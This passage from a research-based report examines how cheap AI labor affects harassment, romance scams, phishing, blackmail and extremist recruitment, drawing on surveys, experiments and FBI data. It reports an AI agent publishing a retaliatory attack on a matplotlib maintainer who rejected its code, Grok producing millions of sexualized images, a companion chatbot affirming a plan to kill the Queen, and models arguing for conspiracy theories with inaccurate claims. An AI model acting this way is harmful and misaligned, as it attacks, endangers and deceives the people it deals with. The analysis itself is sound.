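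The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, each estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) compare the two estimates in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives further figures from the CCDH's sample.

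| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, by AI models, with some checked by hand | random sample of 20,000, with AI assistance |
| What it counted | sexualized images of women | sexualized images of men, women and children |
| Share of images | at least 41% | 65% |
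| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children, and its definition also covered anyone in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH didn't look at the original photographs or the requests, so it couldn't tell how many people had consented. The lower figure is therefore a safer estimate of sexualized images of women, but neither figure counts victims.

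The CCDH also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. If it classified those images correctly, the true total could still be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error.

Grok users needed almost no image-editing skill. If a practiced editor took ten minutes per picture, making 1.8 million pictures would take 300,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 150 people. Grok also posted its answers publicly on a large network, which gave the pictures an audience. A boy who wanted to humiliate a classmate no longer had to find a forum, persuade a volunteer to make the picture and then spread it himself.

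X restricted the feature to paying users on January 8, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week, the company said that nobody could use Grok's X account to produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for images of people in bikinis, but it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

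Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. By July, police had arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children (Masnick, 2026, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*). xAI was fighting lawsuits over the images while suing one of its own users.

### An attack that perhaps nobody ordered

In February 2026 an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small code improvement to matplotlib, a widely used free charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, turned it down because the project requires a person to be involved in each contribution and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word attack that, 404 Media reports, accused him of "gatekeeping."

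Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's operator later told him anonymously that he had set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator usually sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want." He denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When complaints came in, he said, he told the agent only to act more professionally, and he left it running for six more days.

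The agent's instructions, at least in the version he published, contained no request to harm anyone, but they told it not to "stand down" when it was right and called it a "scientific programming God."

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an AI. Activity records show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a person was posing as an AI, but the operator could still have sent the agent an instruction at any time. The case that the agent acted without direction depends heavily on the word of an anonymous person with a reason to play down his part.

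Either way, no person had to do the research or writing. If the operator is telling the truth, the attack didn't require a person with a grudge either. We don't know whether an agent would sustain such a campaign, because this one soon published an apology and attacked nobody else.

The attack did some damage. Shambaugh's impression, which is not based on a systematic count, was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post and not to his reply. The news site Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about the dispute because it contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up.

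The effort now fell on the victim, Shambaugh, who spent hours that same day writing his side of the story. He was unusually well prepared, because he knew how such agents worked and had already removed his personal details from data brokers' sites. Someone who thought an obsessive stranger had written the post might have feared for their safety. Shambaugh also warns that one person with a hundred agents could do this to thousands of people. That seems technically possible, but one attack on one person is little evidence of how well it would work.

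He wants rules that make agents identifiable and let victims trace them to their operators. Such rules could help against a careless operator who uses a commercial service, but much less against a malicious one who runs an open-weight model at home. A general duty to reveal who is behind an account would also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### More perpetrators, or more from each one

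Cheap AI labor can increase harassment by letting each harasser do more or by drawing in people who otherwise wouldn't have bothered. Police can act against a few persistent harassers like Florence, but they can't arrest every teenager who harasses someone by typing a sentence into an app.

The Grok counts cover images, not users, so they don't show which happened. The 1.8 million images could have come from a million people asking once or twice each, or from 18,000 people asking a hundred times each. Surveys provide better evidence on this question, but their results differ greatly.

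Thorn (2025), a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. Six percent of the teenagers said that someone had made a fake nude of them, and 10 percent knew a victim. Of everyone surveyed, 2 percent admitted making one. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, which found that 36.3 percent had been victims and 55.3 percent had created at least one image with a nudifying tool.

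In a class of 25, Thorn's figure implies one or two victims and Steel's implies nine. That gap is too wide to be due to chance. Steel's questions covered images made with consent as well as without, which may partly explain why the surveys differ on how many people made images, but not why they differ on how many were victims. The tools also became more widespread between the two surveys.

Thorn's figures may be too low, since *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) warns that stigma can keep children from reporting such experiences even in an anonymous survey. In that later Thorn survey, 3 percent of minors admitted sharing someone's real nude images without consent. Forwarding real pictures takes no tool, so it would be surprising if making fakes were many times more common. Thorn's 6 percent therefore looks like a reasonable minimum, and Steel's 36 percent needs confirmation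 before anyone relies on it.

Thorn's figures imply about three victims for every admitted creator, but the true ratio is probably lower because some creators won't confess. School cases point to several victims per incident. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims, or about seven per school. One case in North America involved more than 60 victims. But cases with many victims are more likely to reach the news.

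There is better evidence on how beginners start making fake nude images. Medeiros and colleagues analyzed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan, experienced users wrote guides, answered questions and helped newcomers when something failed. The researchers linked these teachers to 56.3 percent of the cases in which a newcomer later created images. Some of those newcomers would presumably have managed alone, since people who ask for lessons are already motivated. Still, many seem to have needed help, and a tool like Grok replaces both the teacher and the volunteer.

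The evidence suggests that easier image-making mainly increases the number of perpetrators, while chatbots and agents let a committed harasser do more. The first effect is better documented, since the evidence for the second comes from only a handful of cases.

### Getting images removed

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to try to remove copies. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal requirement on May 19, 2026, and opened a website for complaints against platforms that fail to comply. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

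An experiment on X suggests that legal pressure speeds up removal. Techopedia describes how researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people in 2024 and reported them. Hindi (2026) reports that X removed the images far more quickly when the complaint cited copyright law than when it cited X's own rules on nonconsensual nudity. The researchers supplied both the images and the complaints, so the difference probably reflects how seriously X took each kind of claim. The 48-hour rule gives victims a claim with similar legal weight. But this was a small test of one platform before the new law, and platforms have not had to publish how they now respond. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges them to release removal figures voluntarily.

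The criminal part of the law seems to have deterred few people at first. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three sites around the time the bill passed the House in April 2025 and MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake pornography, shut down a week later. They used trends in other kinds of pornography to predict how much fake material would have appeared on each site without these events. On one site, users posted about 737 more items a week than predicted, and about 111 more contributors became active. On another, the section for AI-generated images grew by about 103 posts a week more than predicted.

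They conclude that the activity moved instead of shrinking. The data rule out a large drop on these sites, but the cause of the increase is less clear. AI image tools were improving throughout 2025, which could have made the AI sections grow faster than other pornography even without a new law. On the first site, the rise also began before the House vote. The study ended in September 2025, eight months before the removal duty took effect. Prosecutions were rare in that first year, with a single conviction according to The Verge Today.

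Removal also leaves most of the work to the victim, while a harasser with an image generator can make a new version of a picture in seconds. The victim has to find each picture, and Indicator reports that advertisements for paid services can push the official reporting forms down in search results. One of Florence's victims would have had to search at least 15 websites, some of them abroad and set up to ignore removal requests.

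Image matching reduces this work. A platform turns a reported picture into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and blocks later uploads that match it. NCMEC, an American child protection nonprofit, runs a free service called *Take It Down* (almost the same name as the law) that helps people remove sexual images taken before they turned 18. Matching works well against people who repost the same file, including the strangers someone like Florence recruits, but badly against a newly generated picture, which has a different fingerprint even if it shows the same person in much the same pose.

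Fast removal can also take down legitimate pictures. Tech Policy Press warns that such systems attract abusive requests against lawful, consensual material. Lawyers at ZwillGen point out that outsiders can find consent hard to judge, for example when someone gave it and later withdrew it. They add that the law gives platforms little guidance on what evidence to require.

The penalties give platforms more reason to remove lawful pictures. If a platform thinks a request has only a 1 percent chance of being valid, ignoring it still carries an expected penalty of up to $531, assuming the FTC pursues every violation. Deleting a lawful picture costs the platform almost nothing, and image matching can then remove every other copy. A right of appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests would reduce this imbalance without slowing the first removal.

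### Stopping the tools

Removal starts only after the harm has begun, so many proposals aim at the software that makes the images. Restricting it would probably deter casual users most. Few young people told Thorn they had made fake nudes, but most of those who did had learned of the tools through app stores, search engines or social media. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 commercial "nudify" services on Reddit, and they cite an investigation that found more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores. If stores and search engines stopped listing these tools, a curious 14-year-old might never find one.

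In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that sell tools for making fake nude images. It objected that the companies give victims no way to request removal, so a company could address that complaint by adding a form and keep selling the service. Minnesota went further and banned the technology itself, and xAI sued to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but argues that the ban is so broad that it violates freedom of speech. A narrower law could prohibit sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. General image editors would stay legal, but their makers would have to determine who is in a picture and what that person agreed to.

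The most direct evidence is for limits built into the tools, because the number of Grok images on X fell as soon as X began charging for them. The fee may not explain the whole drop, since X introduced it during a public outcry that could have put users off anyway. Paying also links a request to a real name, which may deter harassers more than the price does. It would be encouraging if either the price or the link to a real name deterred many of these users, because both are small obstacles.

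Committed users are harder to stop. Many of the 4chan users whom Medeiros and colleagues studied knew about the new laws and weren't worried by them. When hosting services removed the models and files they needed, the users moved them to other file-sharing sites and private chat groups. The researchers still think hosts can make a difference, and cite Civitai, a large library of image models, which stopped allowing models built to imitate real people. But the ban doesn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

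## Extremist recruitment: one-to-one conversation

An extremist recruiter has to win his target over, whereas a harasser can hurt someone who never answers him. Winning someone over used to take long private conversations. *Tailored Online Interventions* (2015), by the extremism researcher J. M. Berger, describes how supporters of Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held territory in Syria and Iraq, recruited Americans and Europeans this way on Twitter.

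Propaganda can reach millions of people with little effort, but Berger argues that a typical recruit needs more than propaganda. Small teams of Islamic State supporters therefore singled out individuals and lavished attention on them. They looked for receptive people in radical and mainstream Muslim networks, and answered questions from anyone curious who approached them. They surrounded the target with friendly supporters, urged him to distrust everyone else, and moved the conversation to private messages. Then they tried to work out what he might be willing to do, such as posting propaganda, moving to Islamic State territory or carrying out an attack.

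Recruiters often posted 50 or 60 tweets a day, so a target could find someone to talk to at any hour. Some posted more than 250 on certain days, about one every four minutes over a 16-hour day. Conversations that went beyond first contact typically involved at least one person with formal ties to the group, and often four or five.

Some recruiters seem to have been volunteers, so zeal supplied some of the labor that scam compounds get through coercion. But few people had both the zeal and the time. Berger estimates that about 2,000 accounts supported the group mainly in English, but that only "at least dozens" of supporters used these methods on Americans. *How terrorists recruit online and how to stop it* describes their targets as rare individuals on the fringes of society. In Herley's terms, the density of viable targets was very low, which is when high effort per attempt protects the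 most people.

### Opinions, radicalization, membership and violence

Cheap AI conversation might change someone's opinion on one question, or it might radicalize them, meaning that they come to accept an ideology that justifies violence. They might then join a group or commit violence themselves. Evidence that AI can cause one of these outcomes is little evidence that it can cause the others. Berger writes that most people who post in support of Islamic State will never act on that support.

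People can also become violent without joining an organization. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offenses in the EU in 2025. Most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small groups that formed on their own. Hall's *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026) reports that terrorist groups have mostly inspired attacks in Great Britain in recent years and rarely taken part in them.

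Many of these attackers may never have had a recruiter for AI to replace. A study reported by Euronews (2026) found that radicalization, which once took months or years, can now take weeks or days. The study attributes this partly to short online propaganda and the algorithms that spread it, both of which already reach huge audiences at little cost. Some of the protection that came from recruiters' limited time had therefore probably disappeared before chatbots could hold a good conversation. AI would add patient, one-to-one conversation for people who now have only the propaganda.

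### How far AI can move an opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs. They told each model to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved participants an average of 9.4 points toward the model's position, compared with people who had no such conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

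Telling the model about the participant, in some versions including their age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points. In the phishing experiment at TU Braunschweig, personal details nearly doubled the click rate. A detail about someone's work can make a stranger's email look genuine, but it doesn't make an argument for a new tax any stronger. The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

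Extremists would not need a leading commercial model. When the researchers tuned a small open-weight model for persuasion, its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

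AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. A recruiter whose software had to pass as a human friend would face the same limit, because long, instant replies would give it away. Still, a volunteer recruiter is probably closer in skill to the ordinary online worker than to a coached champion debater, so even slowed-down software might argue better than a volunteer.

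Five to ten months later, AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. A single conversation would therefore give a recruiter little lasting influence. Islamic State's recruiters kept in almost constant contact with their targets, and AI makes that kind of repetition easy. Neither study tested the effect of weeks of daily persuasion on the same subject.

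### Arguing for conspiracy theories

These studies used issues from ordinary British politics, such as housing and taxation. Conspiracy theories are closer to extremism, and Europol reports that anti-institutional groups in several EU countries often draw on them.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0-to-100 scale.

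| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference, but a simple instruction to be accurate cut its power to promote the theories by about two thirds. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a model that resists this use, but a recruiter can choose a different one.

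The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the experiment, the AI corrected its false claims in a second conversation, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. They were also reluctant to repeat it in public. After Claude, Gemini or Grok had argued for a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and those increases could be due to chance.

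But the participants heard the correction within minutes, from a source they had no reason to avoid. A recruit who has learned to distrust outsiders may never hear a correction. The experiments also can't show how long the beliefs would have lasted uncorrected, because the researchers had an ethical duty to correct the false claims.

### The man at Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. For about three weeks he had been confiding in Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research center, quotes some of the chatbot's replies. When Chail wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot answered, "That's very wise." When he asked whether he would be able to do it, it answered,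 "Yes. Yes, you will."

Chail's plan predated his use of the chatbot. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, records that Chail conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge a massacre by British troops in Amritsar in 1919. He applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on November 9 and joined Replika on December 2.

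The chatbot may still have strengthened his resolve. One psychiatrist thought Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Another thought its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Chail also believed he and Sarai would be together after his death, which he described as quite a big motive. The judge concluded that he had become psychotic by the day of the offense.

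The chatbot may also have helped stop him. Two weeks earlier, when Chail said he would probably die, it had replied that his purpose was to live. He told police he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

No group had recruited Chail and nobody had designed Sarai to make him violent, so the case is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could turn someone toward violence. It does show how much an isolated person can come to rely on one. Chail wrote that he had lied to nearly everyone except Sarai. A human friend who heard his plan might have called the police, which a companion app won't do unless its supplier watches for such conversations.

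### What extremists have done with chatbots

Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, has warned about "terrorist chatbots" that extremists would build to draw users into their beliefs. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), he calls chatbot radicalization the most difficult AI problem for terrorism law. He had explained part of the difficulty in a 2024 note as reviewer, which said that laws against terrorist speech are written for human speakers.

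By 2025, some chatbots "presented as fun and satirical models" would promote terrorism if prompted, according to John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*. But Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'* reports that Hall considered the threat from generative AI theoretical until there was more evidence of its use.

Europol reported in 2026 that terrorists and violent extremists had used bots and chatbots the previous year to boost recruitment, produce and spread propaganda, and increase online engagement. This shows that extremists are trying the technology, but Europol doesn't say how many people a chatbot has persuaded to join a group or plan an attack.

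### Why a changed opinion is not a recruit

Participants in the persuasion experiments agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a stranger on social media can leave. If only one person in 100 stayed to talk, an effect of 9.4 points would average less than a tenth of a point across everyone the recruiter approached. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that people may not put up with long political discussions outside a survey. This objection is weaker for people who are already curious. Some of the targets Berger describes asked for private contact as soon as they appeared.

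A small average effect could still matter, because a recruiter needs only a few people. Suppose willingness to commit political violence follows a bell curve, and only those more than four standard deviations above the average would act, or about 32 people in a million. If conversations moved everyone up by a tenth of a standard deviation, the number would rise to 48. But this assumes that everyone listens and that an argument moves people toward violence as easily as it moves their views on housing, which none of these experiments tested.

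Recruiters also give a person the contacts he needs to join a group, and check that he isn't an informer. Berger found signs that recruiters who doubted a target's sincerity steered him toward acting alone, which put their network at less risk. AI that could pass for a person would give recruiters and recruits more reason to doubt each other, since the police could run fake recruits as easily as extremists could run fake recruiters. Automated recruitment therefore seems more likely to encourage lone attackers than to add members to a group.

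The person who encourages a lone attacker may not even need to be a genuine supporter of the cause. In 2015 two gunmen attacked a contest for drawings of Muhammad in Garland, Texas. Two days earlier, an American posing as an Islamic State supporter on Twitter had urged "brothers in Texas" to go there with weapons. Many others were promoting the event as a target, so his tweet may have made no difference, but he needed no real connection to the group to write it.

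A sense of belonging may be harder to automate. Europol finds that members of the Com network, a loose set of online groups that promote extreme violence, often want status and recognition. Praise from a chatbot presumably means less to them than praise from their peers.

The target may not realize that he is talking to a chatbot, though. In the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, participants trusted an AI they took for a person more than they trusted an actual person. Software could also play the four or five friends who once surrounded a target. For some people, hiding that the recruiter is software may be unnecessary. Chail asked Sarai whether it loved him only because of its programming, and it told him that it was a robot. He still believed that they would be united after death.

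Constant companionship was the most time-consuming part of the recruiter's work, and AI can probably replace it more easily than it can replace the recruiter's contacts or vetting. That would put isolated people at the greatest risk, particularly those who might act alone.

### Talking people out of it

Cheap AI conversations can also weaken beliefs that extremists exploit. Earlier research had found that short AI dialogues could durably reduce belief in established conspiracy theories, for which models can draw on years of evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works when a theory is only days old. The participants were 472 Americans with conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 with such views about the killing of the activist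 Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

Participants who discussed their theory with an AI ended up believing it about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than those who talked with one about something else. The conversation also reduced belief more than a written list of facts did, by 5.6 points in the first experiment and 6.5 in the second. Because so little was known about the Trump gunman, the AI relied more on urging caution and asking what would count as evidence.

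It is less clear whether the conversations made people more skeptical of later conspiracy theories. Two months after the first experiment, a gunman was found near Trump again, and participants who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking the truth about this second incident would stay hidden. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

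The Kirk conversations also had no detectable effect on support for political violence. Support was already so low among these participants that it had little room to fall, so the result provides almost no evidence about people who do support violence.

Those people may also be the least willing to take part. Recruiters teach their targets to distrust outsiders, and someone who distrusts a debunking program can close the window. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that AI changed people's beliefs more if they already trusted AI. In their first two experiments, participants also found the AI less adversarial when it argued for the conspiracy theory, so people who can choose may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

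A government could contact people who seem to be at risk, but most people who post extremist material never hurt anyone, and some of them might take the contact as proof that the state is persecuting them.

General-purpose chatbots avoid part of this problem, because hundreds of millions of people already use them every week. Someone who asks one about a rumor starts the conversation himself, so nobody has to label him a potential terrorist first. An accurate answer might reach him before a recruiter does. It would probably help less if he has already found a chatbot that agrees with him.

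## Which harms change most when labor becomes cheap

How much an attacker saves by using cheap AI labor depends on how much of the attack's total cost was labor. Even if an AI agent does the attacker's work for almost nothing, other costs remain. Scam gangs still have to launder money, and phishers still have to turn stolen passwords into cash.

### How far the total cost falls

Suppose labor makes up a share s of an attack's cost and becomes k times cheaper, while everything else costs the same as before. The total cost then falls to

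1 − s + s/k

of what it was. (Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much one faster part speeds up a whole program.)

If labor becomes 100 times cheaper, an attack in which labor made up 87 percent of the cost becomes about seven times cheaper, while one in which it made up 30 percent becomes only 1.4 times cheaper. Further cuts in the price of labor would hardly help either attacker, because even free labor would make the first attack only 7.7 times cheaper and leave the second at 1.4.

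The 87 percent is the share of staff in the Myanmar scam division who handled first contact and trust-building. It is only an illustration here, because it is a share of people rather than of costs. Gangs spend little on captives and probably a good deal on specialists, guards and bribes, so conversation may account for much less than 87 percent of their costs.

In the earlier example of a $20 attempt and a $2,000 gain, attacking everyone paid only if at least 1 person in 101 was a viable target. Cutting the cost sevenfold lowers that threshold to about 1 in 720, while cutting it 1.4-fold lowers it only to about 1 in 143. The cost could fall to 20 cents only if labor made up at least 99 percent of the original $20.

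Few complete attacks are likely to meet that condition. At TU Braunschweig, a personal email cost about 85 cents in human work and 3 cents with the software, a 28-fold saving. But if turning the resulting clicks into money cost another 50 cents for each email sent, the total would fall from $1.35 to 53 cents, or about 2.5-fold.

The formula also leaves out limits on capacity, such as a shortage of money mules.

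### The five harms compared

The number of attempts can therefore grow much faster than the damage. Harassment is the main exception, because a man who posts a fake nude image doesn't need the woman in it to do anything, so every completed attempt does damage.

The table lists the harms in order of how many more people each is likely to hurt as labor gets cheaper.

| Harm | Labor that AI removes | Next bottleneck | Is cash-out needed? | People not worth attacking before | Evidence |
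|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Image editing, writing, finding helpers | The harasser's own motive and persistence | No | Nearly anyone with a photo online | Good for images, thin for long campaigns |
| Romance-baiting | Most of the daily conversation | Specialists who extract and launder the money | Yes, though victims send the money themselves | Many, especially skeptics and people with modest savings | Many insider accounts, one small experiment |
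| Spear-phishing | Research and writing | Turning a click into money | Usually | Many, including clerks and small firms | Good for clicks, poor for losses |
| Unmasking and blackmail | Searching and reading | Getting the victim to pay | Yes, but without a mule | Most people with a secret in writing | Good for unmasking, almost none for blackmail of individuals |
| Extremist recruitment | Companionship and argument | Trust, contacts and willingness to act | No | Few, mostly isolated people | Weak |

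Harassment changes most because it required little besides the harasser's own time and skill, and no later step limits him. This ranking is much less certain for stalking campaigns, which depend more on the stalker's persistence than on how fast he can write.

Romance-baiting ranks second because conversation took up so much of the work, and because the targets gangs used to drop can still lose all their savings. This ranking is uncertain because it rests partly on one small experiment, and because scam compounds that use captive workers save less by automating.

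Spear-phishing is the best measured of these harms, and the data show that personalizing an email makes it only modestly riskier than generic phishing. Personalized emails could increase a thousandfold without losses rising nearly as much.

Blackmail is the harm most likely to be ranked wrongly here. Software can find the secrets, but nobody has measured how many ordinary people would pay to keep them quiet. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) offers a hint in its figures on sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish someone's sexual images. It gives losses by age for about 64,000 complaints, and they average $688 each, including people who paid nothing. A few large payments raise that average, and people who lost money may be more likely to complain. But if blackmail using secrets from old mailboxes earned even a tenth as much per attempt, it could easily overtake phishing.

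Recruitment ranks last because few people are receptive to it and no experiment has tested whether AI can lead anyone to violence. The ranking is based on the number of people harmed, though, and a single attacker can kill many.

### AI in the FBI's complaint records

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related complaints for the first time and found 22,364 among 1,008,597, or 2.2 percent. They involved $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3 percent. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

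The count misses any AI that the victim didn't notice. A man who sends his savings to a stranger, for example, can't tell that software translated her messages. Scam-compound workers routinely use ChatGPT, so AI was probably involved in far more than the 7 percent of investment losses labeled as involving it. The FBI also concludes that many victims don't realize how much AI their scam involved. But it infers this from the gap between labeled and total investment losses, and some of that gap must come from frauds that didn't use AI.

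The label also covers cases in which the criminal didn't use AI, because it means only that the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence." A complaint about a fake AI trading program would qualify, and so might one that mentions asking a chatbot whether an offer was a scam. Even when a scammer did use AI, he might have stolen as much without it.

Total losses rose 26 percent in 2025, but that doesn't show that AI caused the rise. Losses rose faster in 2021 (about 64 percent) and 2022 (about 49 percent), and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022. The number of complaints also grew by 17 percent in 2025, from the 859,532 that *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* in Infosecurity Magazine gives for 2024. Even if none of the AI-labeled losses would have happened without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase.

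The changes differ a good deal between types of crime.

| Type of crime | Complaints, 2024 to 2025 | Losses, 2024 to 2025 | Share of 2025 complaints labeled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and stalking | 11,672 to 21,557 (+85%) | $11 million to $28 million (+161%) | 3.5% |
| Investment fraud | 47,919 to 72,984 (+52%) | $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion (+32%) | 6.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 17,910 to 23,159 (+29%) | $672 million to $929 million (+38%) | 2.7% |
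| Business email compromise | 21,442 to 24,768 (+16%) | $2.77 billion to $3.05 billion (+10%) | 0.5% |
| Extortion | 86,415 to 89,129 (+3%) | $143 million to $122 million (−14%) | 2.0% |

The shares in the last column may be too low, because the FBI's breakdown by crime type includes only about 13,500 of the 22,364 labeled complaints.

Harassment complaints rose the most, which fits the ranking but is weak evidence for it, because only 763 of them mentioned AI while the total grew by almost 10,000. Money is also a poor measure of the harm harassment does. Complainants aged 17 or younger filed only 1,053 of these complaints, so the figures would barely reflect fake images made by classmates.

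Complaints are also a poor guide to attempts, because most people who receive a fraudulent email delete it without reporting it. Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025. Criminals are unlikely to have sent a third fewer phishing emails, so people probably reported a smaller share of them. Extortion attempts may have risen without causing more damage, since complaints went up slightly while losses fell.

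If gangs pursue poorer people because AI lowers the cost of conversing with them, the average loss should fall. The average loss per investment fraud complaint fell from about $137,100 in 2024 to $118,500 in 2025, but the average for romance fraud rose from about $37,500 to $40,100. The FBI gives each complaint only one type, and the compounds' victims could appear under either, so we can't tell from these figures whether the prediction is correct.

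### Little change on the criminal forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found less upheaval from AI among cybercriminals than many people feared, and its advice to governments and companies is "don't panic." The researchers collected 97,895 threads with AI-related keywords from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums and read more than 3,000 of them closely. The threads ran from ChatGPT's release to December 2025, and the researchers later added threads up to July 2026.

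Their main reason is that most of these criminals weren't held back by a lack of technical skill. Forum users already shared or sold ready-made scripts, so a chatbot that writes code added little. Beginners who tried one often couldn't tell what was wrong when the code failed. Tricks for getting around a model's refusals usually stopped working within a week. By 2026 many users were coding with Anthropic's Claude, but a common complaint was that they had finished a project and couldn't make money from it.

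Most of this skepticism concerns hacking. But Hughes and colleagues found real uptake of AI in approach emails, social media bots and some romance scams, where most of the work is the writing and conversation that used to take up an attacker's time. Even there, users complained that returns were falling. Some romance scammers said that they were losing customers to AI companions and that people had become warier of strangers. As in Herley's model, though, lower profits don't necessarily lead to fewer attempts.

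The Cambridge researchers consider harassment a more urgent problem than traditional cybercrime. In 2023 one forum user was already charging $1 each for AI-made nude images of any woman the buyer chose.

A second forum study supports the idea that cash-out is the next bottleneck. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (*All the Pieces Matter!*, 2026) examined 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, and assigned each community to a stage of fraud. They found 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, 62 percent of them in the hacking community. Only eight came from the two communities that discuss attacking banks and laundering money. Those two communities are small, but they would have produced about 52 if they had mentioned AI at the average rate for all nine.

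Posts about laundering also drew more replies than posts on any other topic. One explanation is that each case needs its own advice, which would make this work harder to automate with a fixed script.

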